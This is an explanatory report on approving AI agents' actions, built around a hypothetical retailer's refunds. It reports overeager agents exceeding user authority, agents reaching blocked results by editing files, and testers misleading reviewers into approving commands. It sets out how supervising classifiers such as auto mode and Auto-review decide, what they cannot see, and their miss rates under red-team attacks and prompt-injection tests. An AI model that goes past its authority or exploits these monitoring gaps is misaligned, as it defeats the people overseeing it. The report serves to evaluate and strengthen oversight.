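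Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the consequence may have helped further, by 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but the plausible range runs from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point deterioration. Hossain and colleagues did not register their analysis in advance and describe it as exploratory. Even with the best screen, reviewers approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. They also took twice as long as with the short description and refused slightly more of the safe requests.

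The retailer could replace "Refund £60 to card ending 4417" with "This card did not pay for the order, and it has received two other refunds this week." Software would have to find those facts, and a reviewer who relies on the statement will probably miss whatever the software missed. In a separate test, the monitor that Hossain and colleagues built to produce such statements detected 89.2% of 120 violations.

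### Record a view before seeing the agent's

One possible remedy for anchoring is to have the reviewer write down her own decision before she sees the agent's. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this and cite a 2021 experiment in which measures that made people think for themselves reduced their overreliance on AI advice. Users may dislike systems that make them think for themselves. The experiment concerned advice on decisions, and Mitchell and colleagues do not test the method on people who approve agents' actions.

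It should suit the retailer's complaints fairly well because there are only a few possible answers, such as a refund, a voucher or a refusal, but it would take too long to use on every complaint. It suits long tasks badly because a reviewer who worked out every step in advance would be doing the agent's job.

The retailer could use it on a random sample. Suppose the team leader decides 50 complaints a week without seeing the agent's proposals, and disagrees with the agent on 5 of them. If she overrules the agent on only 4 of every 1,000 complaints when she sees the proposal first, most of her approvals are probably not independent judgements. Deciding the sampled complaints herself would also keep her in practice, which partly addresses Bainbridge's concern.

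### Review related actions together

In batch review, an agent finishes a logical unit of work and then shows the reviewer all the changes at once. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that this helps people evaluate related actions together. In the invoice example, someone who saw the copying and the sending side by side would have a better chance of connecting them. At the retailer, a reviewer could notice that three refunds, each of which looked harmless separately, went to one card.

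There is little direct evidence that reviewing agents' actions in batches improves decisions, and the Cigna case shows how badly it can work. A batch helps only if it makes patterns visible and lets the reviewer open any case and remove it from the batch. The retailer could sort an afternoon's refunds by reason, put unusual amounts at the top and mark accounts that appear more than once. It would have to hold the payments until someone had reviewed them, so customers would wait a few hours longer.

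Making agents' records easier to read can also increase people's false confidence. Hossain and colleagues cite a study of an interface that had this effect, even though it helped people find errors faster.

### Separate the roles and rotate the reviewers

A developer who approves an agent's command usually wants it to run, because her task can't continue until it does. *Role separation* gives the decision to someone who doesn't benefit from approving. Mitchell and colleagues also advise businesses to remove targets that reward volume, like those Cigna's scorecards seem to have included. None of the experiments described here isolates how role separation affects the approval of agents' actions. The participants in the two independent experiments had no task to finish and did better than Anthropic's testers, which is encouraging, but the experiments differed in too many other ways to credit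 role separation for the difference.

A separate reviewer usually knows less about the work. The retailer could let team leaders handle complaints as usual but send their largest refunds to someone in finance who knows the payment system and has no queue to clear. Passi and Singh add that whoever gets the job needs the time, training and authority to stop the agent. They want businesses to count review as part of a person's work instead of adding it to a full workload.

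*Rotation* moves people between reviewing and other tasks. Yu and colleagues propose it for code review, along with "streak audits", in which somebody rechecks a reviewer's work after a long run of approvals, but they tested neither. Judging by Anthropic's figures, short sessions would probably help, but only up to a point, since even fresh testers caught only 17%.

What reviewers rotate to also matters. Yu and colleagues found that among people who had reviewed the work of several agents, approvals rose by similar amounts for three of the four agents. The samples were small, but the result suggests that moving a reviewer from one agent to another might not break the habit. The retailer would do better to have its reviewers spend a day each week handling complaints themselves.

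### Plant tests for human reviewers

A *planted test* shows a reviewer a harmless version of an action known to be unacceptable, to see whether she catches it. Airports have long tested baggage screeners this way by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags, and Mitchell and colleagues cite research on the practice. Anthropic's study was a planted test, so the method works for measuring people who approve agents' actions, but regular tests have not been proven to make those people more careful.

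Johann Laux, one of the philosophers and lawyers who proposed anticipatory oversight, says in an Oxford Internet Institute podcast that a company can give an overseer two sheets of instructions and tick a box to say it has trained her. To know whether the instructions work, it would have to test her afterwards. He concedes that testing is slow and expensive. He also notes that people tend to trust an AI system more when they hear that a human oversees it, so an ineffective overseer can do harm by making others less careful.

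The retailer could start with one fake refund per reviewer per week. Its payment system would discard the fake even if the reviewer approved it. Since each reviewer already gets about one unacceptable action per shift, one more a week would hardly change the work. Ten reviewers would produce 40 results in four weeks. If they caught 30, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 86%, which is precise enough to tell a working check from a useless one. Four tests per reviewer would be too few to judge any individual.

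The fakes should include several kinds of breach, such as a refund to a stranger's account, a payment split to avoid the £500 limit, and a second refund for the same order. The retailer should also plant a few unusual but acceptable refunds. Otherwise, a reviewer could get a perfect score by refusing anything unusual.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure without doing the job better. They suggest using missed tests to trigger a break, rotation or retraining. If most of the team misses the same kind of fake, the screen or the workload is a more likely cause than the people. If the reviewers still miss most of the misdirected refunds after the retailer has fixed both, the retailer should stop counting their approval as protection against that breach and have the payment system block refunds to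 any account that didn't pay.

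## Test a supervising agent before it replaces a human approval

Before the retailer hands approvals to a supervising agent because people miss so much, it should find out how often that agent makes mistakes, and in what kinds of case. The best public evidence on supervising agents comes from two coding products, Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's Auto-review, whose makers have published the designs and some test results.

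### How auto mode reaches a decision

Auto mode starts with an allowlist. Actions that can't change anything, such as searching files, run at once, and so do actions that match the user's own permission rules. Auto mode ignores rules broad enough to let an agent run any code, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier. Most edits to files inside the project also run at once, since developers can inspect and undo them later. This saves time and money, but neither a person nor the classifier checks these actions before they run.

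The remaining actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to a fast filter, where the classifier answers only yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If the filter blocks an action, the same model reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step, and the second answer decides. Most actions pass the filter, so Anthropic runs the slower reasoning only on the few that don't. The reasoning stage can reduce false alarms by cancelling blocks. Its drawback is that it can't add blocks, so it can't catch harmful actions the filter missed, and it may let through some that the filter stopped.

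The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, because an agent can argue persuasively for a bad action. It also doesn't receive the files and web pages the agent has read, because they may contain hostile instructions. A separate program scans that material and warns the working agent about anything suspicious.

The classifier therefore can't check some facts. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent chose the running job with the most similar name. If the user never named a job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the name up or invented it. Anthropic's own software now supplies a few of the missing facts. For example, before a command that would discard unsaved work, the software checks whether there is any and passes the result to the classifier.

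The retailer would face the same choice. A supervising agent that received only the customer's message and the proposed refund couldn't tell who owns the account receiving the money. The retailer should provide that information from its payment records, since the working agent's summary might be wrong.

When the classifier blocks an action, the working agent receives the reason and tries a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code starts asking a person again. If the classifier returns no answer, the action doesn't run, according to Anthropic's current *permission modes* documentation.

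### How Auto-review reaches a decision

Codex relies first on a sandbox, which limits the files an agent can change and its internet access. The working agent acts freely inside these limits. When it asks to cross them, a separate agent decides whether that one action may run. Trębacz and colleagues keep the roles apart because an agent whose job is to finish the task is under pressure to treat the boundary as an obstacle.

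In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 were requests to leave it. The reviewer approved 713 requests and denied 7. After four of the denials, the working agent found a safer way to continue. After the other three, it stopped and asked the user, so a person received 3 requests instead of 720.

The reviewer never judges actions inside the sandbox. That may be acceptable for a programmer whose agent edits copies of files, but a sandbox would help the retailer much less, because paying a refund or writing to a customer always affects the outside world. The retailer's supervising agent would have to judge a far larger share of actions than the 7.2% reviewed in Codex.

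OpenAI also shows its reviewer more than Anthropic shows auto mode's classifier. According to OpenAI, the reviewer usually receives the agent's visible updates and the results of its actions, but not its hidden reasoning. The reviewer can also look up missing facts, but rarely does. It can therefore verify more than the classifier can, but it is also more exposed to the agent's own account of events. When Anthropic tried adding the agent's messages and results to its classifier's input, performance on overeager actions got worse. OpenAI has not published a matching comparison, so its choice may still be right for its own models.

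Both companies say their reviewers can fail. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands, and they do not expect such systems to offer firm guarantees. They add that Auto-review does not protect against a working agent that deliberately hides its aims.

### The vendors' first tests

Anthropic published results in March 2026 for three sets of cases. An action is *overeager* if the agent is trying to help but goes further than the user wanted.

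| Cases | Number | Error measured | Fast filter alone | With the reasoning stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions by employees' agents | 10,000 | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage cut false alarms to about a twentieth of their earlier level, but it more than doubled the misses in both sets of dangerous actions. Developers might accept that trade-off, since they would go back to working without checks if a tool wrongly blocked one action in twelve. The retailer might prefer a different balance for large refunds, where a short delay does less harm than a lost payment.

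Anthropic calls 17% "the honest number", but it comes from only 52 actions, or about nine misses. The *Wilson interval*, a standard way to estimate the uncertainty in a proportion, gives a plausible range for the true rate:

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the observed rate of 9/52, $n$ is 52, and $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The interval runs from 9.4% to 29.7%, so the classifier may miss anywhere from about one in eleven overeager actions to nearly one in three. The false-alarm rate is much more certain, at about 0.3% to 0.5%, because it is based on 10,000 actions.

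The interval accounts only for chance, not for how the 52 actions were selected. Anthropic collected them from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later. The set therefore excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which may well be harder for a classifier to catch too. The 1,000 synthetic leaks avoid this problem, but a made-up leak may be more obvious than a real one.

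OpenAI's figures from April 2026 are harder to assess. Auto-review denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions, but Trębacz and colleagues don't say how many there were. If it denied 28 of 31, the true rate could plausibly be from 75% to 97%, whereas if it denied 903 of 1,000, the range would be only 88% to 92%. Auto-review also denied 99.3% of synthetic actions that followed hostile instructions to run outside code, expose secrets or upload data. This rate fell to 90.2% when the test included destructive deletions and data tampering, although Trębacz and colleagues thought most of the extra misses weren't serious enough to block.

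Their evidence on false alarms has another weakness. Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that OpenAI staff had approved, which suggests it wrongly blocks about 0.9%. But people often approve without looking, so some of those denials may have been correct.

The two companies' miss rates, 17% and 9.7%, don't show that Auto-review is better, because one was measured on real actions and the other on synthetic ones, and the reviewers enforce different boundaries.

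### Later tests of auto mode

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. It shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic, which then gave the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never received. Auto mode caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

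The held-back attacks are the valuable part of this test because they show that Anthropic did more than patch the examples it was given. But Anthropic published no sample size, and the attacks were deliberately more malicious than an agent's ordinary mistakes. Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in real use.

In the comparison of real sessions, 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval contained serious unrequested harm, against 2.4% in auto mode. "Serious" meant at least 7 on a ten-point scale, such as deleting rows from a live database. Besides the AI grader and users' choice of mode, another problem is that the percentages count only sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged. Suppose each mode had 1,000 sessions, 6 of them seriously harmful. If the systems flagged 100 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the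 rates would be 6% and 2.4%, even though the modes were equally safe. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, to try 72 scenarios with hostile instructions, ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode. But on average only 0.09% succeeded against Claude models with no classifier, so the result mostly reflects the working agents' own resistance, which left the classifier almost nothing to catch.

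The reviewer's effect may be easier to see in Codex, where the attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time when GPT-5.6 Sol had full access and 5.83% under Auto-review. Full access also removes the sandbox, so the reviewer may not account for the whole difference. OpenAI had updated Auto-review by the time these results appeared.

The developer Simon Willison predicted a coding-agent security disaster in 2026. He would love to believe that Anthropic has solved the problem for Claude Code users, but asks for "more independent confirmation" (Willison, 2026).

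### Independent tests

Independent researchers have found much higher miss rates on harder cases. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests to maintain computer systems. Each request had a clear purpose but left out something important, such as which items to delete. The agents took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that exceeded the user's authority.

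Part of the problem was that 93 of the 253 actions never reached the classifier, because they were file edits inside the project. When an agent lacked its usual tool, it often got the same result by editing a file. Among the 160 actions it judged, the classifier still missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones.

Ji and colleagues say these results do not contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they chose ambiguous requests on purpose. They also tested an early version, and the figures depend on where they drew the line in requests they had made vague. But real customers and managers are often vague, so the retailer can't dismiss such cases as artificial.

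*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines a different weakness. A common command tells a project to delete its temporary files and rebuild itself. In one project it deletes only those files, but in another, a build file defines the command so that it also deletes the source code. A reviewer that receives only the command can't tell which of these it will do.

Their alternative, Caper, runs each command in a sealed copy of the workspace with no internet access. It then gives a reviewing model a short report of what changed. If the model approves, the changes stay. If not, Caper restores the earlier state and sends the working agent the reason.

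Wu and colleagues tested this on 102 tasks in which running an ordinary-looking tool would destroy a file. Each task had a "safe twin" with the same request and command but a harmless tool. With auto mode's classifier, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. When they replaced the classifier with Caper inside Claude Code, the rate fell to 6.9%. On a more varied set of 682 tasks, the improvement was smaller, from 14.8% to 10.0%.

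Wu and colleagues ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as the classifier and another company's model as the working agent, so these rates don't describe the product that Anthropic's customers use. They also ran each task only once, and they built the system that did better. The comparison between reviewers is still fair, because both used the same models.

Further experiments, in a simpler setup outside Claude Code, help to explain the gain. Without the report of effects, Caper's reviewing model let 17.6% of dangerous tasks end in harm and blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. With the report, it let 7.8% end in harm and blocked 1.0% of the twins. When the model had to predict a command's effects instead of observing them, it prevented harm at least as well but still blocked 61.8% of the twins. A weaker model with the report made far fewer false alarms but allowed slightly more harm, so better evidence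 didn't make up for poor judgement.

The retailer's payment system could show the supervising agent a statement of consequences, like those Hossain and colleagues showed people. The system would have to calculate a refund's effects rather than make the payment and reverse it, because Caper can't undo anything that leaves the sealed copy.

### Recognising danger and judging consent

Better evidence about an action's effects doesn't show whether anyone allowed it. In most of the auto mode misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger and misjudged only whether anyone had consented to the action. Anthropic gives no count, but if it examined only the nine or so misses among the 52 real actions, "most" could mean as few as five.

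Another Anthropic experiment supports this finding. A version of the classifier that received the agent's actions without the user's messages had the lowest miss rate, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for. The classifier therefore needs the user's messages to keep false alarms down, but it can also misread them. This may be why the reasoning stage adds misses, since it has more opportunity to misread a message as justifying a dangerous action, though Anthropic doesn't say so. The high miss rate that Ji and colleagues found on vague requests is also consistent with this explanation.

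Detecting danger and judging authorisation require different evidence. Deleting a customer database is dangerous at almost any company, so a model can learn to recognise the danger from thousands of examples at other companies. Whether the head of IT approved this deletion today is specific to one company, and the conversation may not include that information.

More capable models should improve at both. Trębacz and colleagues report that stronger models were better at recognising risks and at working out what users intended. Auto mode can also judge authority well when a request is explicit. In an incident inside Anthropic, an employee asked for read-only access to billing data, the agent tried to grant full control of the account, and auto mode caught the mismatch. But no model, however capable, can find a permission that nobody gave or recorded.

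People also struggle with unclear permission. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a test of agents that handle office email, calendars and support tickets. The test checks separately whether an agent achieved the goal and whether it changed only what it was authorised to change. Its designers considered 13 tasks ambiguous, but human annotators agreed that the agent should have asked for clarification in only 10 of them. In the other three, what looks like a reviewer's mistake may be a reasonable difference of opinion.

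How an AI reviewer approaches a decision can greatly affect its accuracy. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tests AI reviewers on sets of four related cases, where the operation stays the same but the permission changes. A reviewer that simply gave a decision got all four cases right in 22 of 40 sets, compared with 34 of 40 for one that followed a fixed schema. The researchers wrote the cases, so these results aren't failure rates for real work, but they suggest that a business can improve decisions about authority without waiting for a better model.

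The retailer could give its supervising agent a record of every approval, stating who approved what, for which order, up to what amount and until when. If a customer writes that "your manager said I could have a full refund", the agent would look for the manager's approval in the record instead of judging how convincing the message sounds. If it finds none, it should pass the case to a person. The agent can then settle many questions about consent by comparing facts, which software does well. The record's wording is still open to interpretation, and somebody has to keep the record up to date.

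A low miss rate on dangerous actions is therefore good evidence for letting an agent detect them, but weak evidence for letting it decide who has authorised what. The retailer should test the two abilities separately.

### What the rates mean for the retailer

Suppose the retailer's supervising agent has the 11% miss rate that auto mode had on the commands in the study with 1,053 testers, and a false-alarm rate of 0.4%. Each day, it blocks about 9 of the 10 unacceptable actions and lets about 1 through. It also blocks about 40 of the 9,990 acceptable actions.

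Only about 18% of its blocks are therefore correct. If $\pi$ is the share of actions that are unacceptable, $m$ the miss rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the share of correct blocks is:

$$\frac{\pi(1-m)}{\pi(1-m)+(1-\pi)f}$$

With $\pi$ at 0.001, this gives 0.00089 / (0.00089 + 0.003996), or 18%. If the retailer had 100 unacceptable actions a day instead of 10, about 69% of the same agent's blocks would be correct. If nearly every block in a vendor's demonstration is correct, the reason may therefore be only that the demonstration contained many bad actions.

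Changing the assumptions changes the day considerably:

| Assumed rates | Good actions blocked | Bad actions blocked | Bad actions let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% missed, 0.4% false alarms | 40 | 9 | 1 |
| 17% missed, 0.4% false alarms | 40 | 8 | 2 |
| 30% missed, 0.4% false alarms | 40 | 7 | 3 |
| 70.3% missed, 31.9% false alarms | about 3,190 | 3 | 7 |

The bottom row uses Ji and colleagues' results on vague requests, and it would be far too pessimistic for a whole day of refunds. But if just 500 of the retailer's 10,000 actions were that vague, they alone would produce about 160 false alarms.

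In Claude Code, a false alarm often does little harm because the agent tries another route. The retailer's agent usually has no other way to pay a customer what she is owed, so most blocked refunds would go to a person. Most of the 49 blocks are wrong, but if each took five minutes to check, the checking would take about four hours of work a day instead of 83.

To tell whether a supervising agent is useful, a company needs to know how many of the agent's blocks were correct, not just how many there were. The payroll company Gusto found at least one blocked action in about 10% of its auto mode sessions, which Anthropic cites as evidence that the classifier is "doing real work". But with a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, false alarms alone would produce that percentage if each session had about 26 reviewed actions.

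### Trials outside coding

Hardly any published figures cover the retailer's kind of work. Deloitte's *Taking a first step* describes a trial of guardian agents in lending operations. The agents checked work at several points, from identifying what a customer wanted to the final compliance review, and covered outputs such as loan payoff data and email summaries. Deloitte says they looked for invented facts, missing information and breaches of the rules. But it publishes no miss rate, false-alarm rate or comparison with human reviewers, so the trial shows only that a company can build such a system.

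In Yan's study of simulated everyday personal tasks, an AI reviewer blocked about 54% of overreaching actions, well below the catch rates that Anthropic and OpenAI report for coding. One experiment with one setup doesn't prove that other work is harder to supervise, but the gap is a good reason for the retailer not to rely on a figure from software development.

Coding may also be an unusually easy place to begin, because developers can undo most mistakes and their tools keep a detailed record of every change. The businesses that use auto mode still keep some human review. Adobe uses it for agents that update prices and promotions on its website in more than 90 countries, but engineers review the finished changes. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro lets several sessions run in auto mode but approves actions individually when they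 affect other teams.

### Check the default settings

A business may already have replaced human approvals without testing anything. In August 2026, auto mode was still optional for Claude Code's enterprise customers. According to Anthropic, it is now the starting mode on every plan for new interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) confirms this as of 12 November.

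Manual approval is the default, however, for organisations that use Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the American health privacy law, and for automated runs without a user present. Administrators can also choose another default or turn auto mode off. Anthropic still recommends human review for sensitive operations, so leaving the default unchanged won't suit all of a company's work.

OpenAI made the opposite choice with Codex, which, as of May 2026, sent approval requests to the user unless someone selected the reviewing agent (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI Granular Approval Policies and the Auto-Review Subagent*). OpenAI's account of its own use of Codex (2026) also shows Auto-review as a setting that an organisation turns on. Defaults change quickly, so the retailer should recheck them after each update.

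### Run a trial without giving the agent control

The retailer can first let the supervising agent record its decisions without enforcing them, while people continue to approve refunds. Anthropic recommends this for Claude Approvals, a newer tool that approves routine code changes under a team's written policy. The company advises most customers to begin in "observe-only mode" before they require the tool's approval, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026).

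Four weeks of observation would measure false alarms well, because a person could check every block the agent proposed, about 1,400 at the rates in the example. The same four weeks would give a poor measure of misses, because they would be scattered among nearly 10,000 allowed actions a day. Someone who checked 1,000 allowed actions at random would have only about a one-in-nine chance of finding even one miss.

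To measure misses, the retailer needs a set of refunds it already knows are unacceptable. It could collect past mistakes and add the fakes it plants for its human reviewers. If the supervising agent missed 17 of 150, its miss rate would be 11%, with a plausible range of about 7% to 17%. The retailer should calculate the rate separately for each kind of breach, because a good average could hide a complete failure on split payments. Each kind will then have fewer cases and a wider range, so the retailer should include the most examples of the costliest breaches.

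To test whether a supervising agent checks authorisation, the retailer can write two versions of the same refund request, one with a valid approval and one without. The agent should allow the first and block the second. If it allows both or blocks both, the approval made no difference to its decision.

The wording of the cases matters too. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) gave agents harmless tasks in two versions, one of which spelled out what the agent was authorised to do. Claude Code's rate of overeager actions was zero with that statement and 17.1% without it. These agents were doing the work rather than supervising it, but a reviewer's test could be misleading for the same reason if every case states its own limits. The retailer should use messages as customers and managers really write them.

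The retailer should also withhold some cases from the vendor, as Apollo did, and give the same cases to its human reviewers under normal working conditions. Anthropic says that auto mode greatly improves on having no checks, but is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action. The retailer needs to measure its own reviewers to know which comparison applies. It should decide before the trial how many misses of each kind it can accept, because four weeks of faster refunds may make almost any result look good enough.

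## Divide decisions between people and supervising agents

The retailer's staff can check the 49 or so actions that the supervising agent blocks each day. They can't recheck all of the 9,951 or so it allows, so the retailer has to choose which of those a person should review.

### When a human check pays for itself

Suppose the supervising agent has allowed an action. Let $p$ be the chance that the action is unacceptable anyway, $L$ the loss if it goes ahead, $c$ the cost of a human review, and $d$ the chance that the reviewer catches a bad action. Without a review, the expected loss is $pL$. With one, the retailer pays $c$ and still loses $L$ whenever the action is bad and the reviewer misses it. The review pays for itself if:

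$$c + p(1-d)L < pL$$

This simplifies to:

$$p \times d \times L > c$$

If the supervising agent misses 11% of the day's ten bad actions, about 1.1 of the 9,951 allowed actions are bad, so $p$ is about 0.00011. A five-minute review at £12 an hour costs £1. If the reviewer catches 5% of bad actions, the review is worthwhile only when the loss from a bad action exceeds about £182,000. If she catches 50%, the threshold falls to about £18,000. The retailer's refunds stop at £500, so rechecking ordinary ones wastes money. Losing the customer database could easily cost more than £182,000, so a person should approve its deletion even if she catches only 5% of bad actions.

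The right value for $d$ is the catch rate on actions the supervising agent has already allowed, which was about 5% for Anthropic's testers. Using their overall rate of 13.6% would put the break-even loss at about £67,000, which is much too low.

The retailer can also look for groups of actions where $p$ is higher than average. Suppose 1 in 200 allowed refunds to a newly added card is bad. With a 50% catch rate, a review pays for itself on any refund above £400.

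### Why the catch rate falls

Reviewers catch a smaller share of bad actions as their workload grows. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models an AI guard that gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100 and sends every action scoring at or above a threshold to a human reviewer. A lower threshold gives the reviewer more cases and makes her less reliable, so the best threshold depends on how much she has already reviewed.

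For example, suppose the retailer sends a reviewer the 100 riskiest allowed actions each day, and these include an average of 0.5 bad actions out of the day's 1.1. If she catches half, she stops one bad action every four days. If the retailer sends her 1,000 actions, they might include 0.9 bad ones, but if her catch rate drops to 5%, she stops only one every 22 days. These figures are invented, but Anthropic's testers showed a similar decline over long sessions. Each extra case therefore takes up the reviewer's time and also reduces her attention to the others.

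Even a rested reviewer has little reason to look closely. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that shallow review is rational when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote. Someone who checked 100 randomly chosen allowed actions a day would come across a bad one about once every 90 working days. The same work notes that researchers have rarely tested whether findings about reviewing an AI system's suggestions also apply to its autonomous actions, so the retailer should measure $d$ for its own staff.

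### What the formula omits

The formula doesn't cover rights or legal duties. If the law requires a person to corroborate a dismissal, the retailer can't skip this step even if $pdL$ is less than £1. Discriminating against a customer is also unacceptable, even if the expected compensation is small. $L$ should include losses to other people, such as a customer who can't pay her rent because her refund went to a stranger.

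The formula also leaves out the cost of wrongly refusing good actions. If the retailer's reviewer refused 14% of good actions, as the best-informed volunteers did in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, and each mistake cost £5 in lost goodwill, a review would really cost about £1.70.

Averages are a poor guide to losses that could close the business. Most owners would pay more than £100 to remove a one-in-10,000 chance of losing £1 million if the loss would ruin them. The rule may also change people's behaviour. If customers learn that the retailer reviews only refunds above £400, fraudsters will ask for £390, and $p$ will rise just below the limit.

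### Sort actions by kind

The retailer can't estimate all these quantities for every refund, but it can sort its actions into kinds and decide once for each kind. It should first ask whether a norm covers the case. If nobody has decided how to treat a late return after a bereavement, $p$ has no meaning, and a person has to decide. If the same £60 question comes up 200 times a year, that decision determines £12,000 of payments a year.

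If a norm does cover the case, the next consideration is the *size of the loss*, minus whatever the retailer can recover. *Reversibility* matters because it lowers $L$. The retailer can cancel an unspent voucher but probably can't recover money from a stranger's account. Sometimes it can make an action reversible for less than it would cost to review it, for example by holding large refunds for a day or backing up records before deleting them.

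*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a simpler rule, in which an agent escalates if its confidence is too low, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds a spending limit. Its examples of irreversible actions include sending emails, so the retailer would have to ask a person about every message to a customer. The retailer would do better to raise $L$ when an action is irreversible.

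*Novelty* matters because the retailer estimates $p$ from past cases. If it recalls a faulty kettle, its records of ordinary refunds are little help in estimating $p$ for refunds under the recall. Staff could review the first few hundred recall refunds. As a rule of thumb, if they find no bad actions among $n$ cases, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as $3/n$. If they find none in 300 refunds, that upper limit is 1%, assuming they would have noticed a bad one.

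The retailer might end up with a division like this:

| Action | Main consideration | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| £60 refund for a broken kettle | Clear norm and small loss | Supervising agent |
| Refund to a card that didn't pay | A fixed rule settles it | Payment system, which refuses |
| Late return after a bereavement | No norm yet | Person responsible for refund policy |
| First 300 refunds under a recall | No record to estimate $p$ | Team leader |
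| Deletion of customer records | Large loss, hard to undo | Named manager, after a backup |

### How coding tools divide the work

Codex and Claude Code mostly involve a person after the supervising agent has blocked an action. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex sessions stop for human approval roughly 200 times less often under Auto-review than in manual mode. In OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 actions, only 3 reached a person, and all 3 were denials that the working agent couldn't work around. Nobody was asked about the 713 actions that the supervising agent approved, so although people can overturn a mistaken denial, they have almost no chance to catch an action it should have blocked.

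Auto mode also brings in a person only after it has blocked actions, either three in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that any allowed action resets the consecutive count, while the session total keeps rising until it triggers a return to manual approval. Customers can't change either limit. Auto mode resumes when the user approves the action in question. In an automated run with nobody to ask, the blocked action doesn't run and Claude continues working.

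Three denials in a row are a useful warning. The retailer's supervising agent denies about 0.49% of actions, so if denials were independent, three in a row would occur only about once in 8.5 million actions. A run of three therefore nearly always has a common cause, such as an approval missing from the records or an agent that keeps trying to do something forbidden. The limit of twenty denials is less informative for a busy agent. If the retailer's whole day counted as one session, false alarms alone would trigger it twice.

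Neither limit depends on the size of the loss. A blocked attempt to send £50,000 to a stranger counts the same as a return that is one day late, so the retailer should add a trigger based on the amount at stake. Claude Code's *ask rules* similarly let an organisation name actions that always need a person's approval. No permission mode approves these actions automatically, not even the one that skips most other checks.

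### When an agent decides whether to ask

With an ask rule, the organisation decides when a person must look. Some designs leave this to the agent. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) derives the best threshold for an agent that can either act on its own prediction or pass the task to a person. If a person's time costs $c$ and an error costs $L$, the agent should ask whenever its chance of being right is below:

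$$1 - \frac{c}{L}$$

With $c$ at £1 and $L$ at £60, the agent should ask when it is less than 98.3% sure. The formula assumes that the person is always right. If she catches only a share $d$ of errors, the threshold becomes $1 - c/(dL)$, which is 96.7% for a catch rate of 50% and 66.7% for 5%. An agent should therefore ask a poor reviewer less often. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) similarly finds that junior AI agents should pass work to a senior agent more readily when the senior agent is reliable.

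These thresholds work only if the agent accurately estimates its chance of being wrong. Suppose it is 97.5% likely to be right but estimates 98.5%. It goes ahead without review, although a perfect reviewer would cost £1 and prevent £1.50 in expected losses. *Act or Escalate?* proves that expected cost rises with the size of the systematic bias in these estimates.

Confident mistakes are a more serious problem, because the reviewer sees only what the agent considers doubtful. If the agent has doubts about one in five of its bad actions, and the reviewer catches half of the ones she sees, $d$ is 10%. Even a perfect reviewer couldn't raise it above 20%. She might also think an empty queue means all is well, when the agent has failed to notice its mistakes.

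### An agent that learns when to ask

Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, study whether an agent can learn to ask at the right moments. In their model, an AI system proposes an action, and the agent chooses either to "play", which means going ahead, or to "ask". At the same time, a human chooses whether to "trust" or "oversee":

| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays | The proposed action runs | The proposed action runs |
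| Agent asks | The proposed action runs | The human can keep, replace or stop it |

The human can't stop an agent that chooses to play rather than ask. Overman and Bayati designed the game this way to represent situations where forced intervention is impossible or too expensive. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) extends the idea to an agent and a human who each have private information. The human's willingness to oversee still has no effect unless the agent asks.

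Overman and Bayati prove that, under certain conditions, an agent that gains by asking less can't make the human worse off. They assume that each side's expected value has a shared part, $\Phi$, and a part that depends only on the other side's strategy:

$$V_{\text{agent}} = \Phi + U_{\text{agent}}(\text{human's strategy})$$

$$V_{\text{human}} = \Phi + U_{\text{human}}(\text{agent's strategy})$$

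If the agent gains by switching from asking to playing while the human's strategy stays the same, the gain must come from $\Phi$, which the human shares. She could still lose if $U_{\text{human}}$ fell, but the theorem assumes it doesn't, which rules out any separate benefit to her from being asked.

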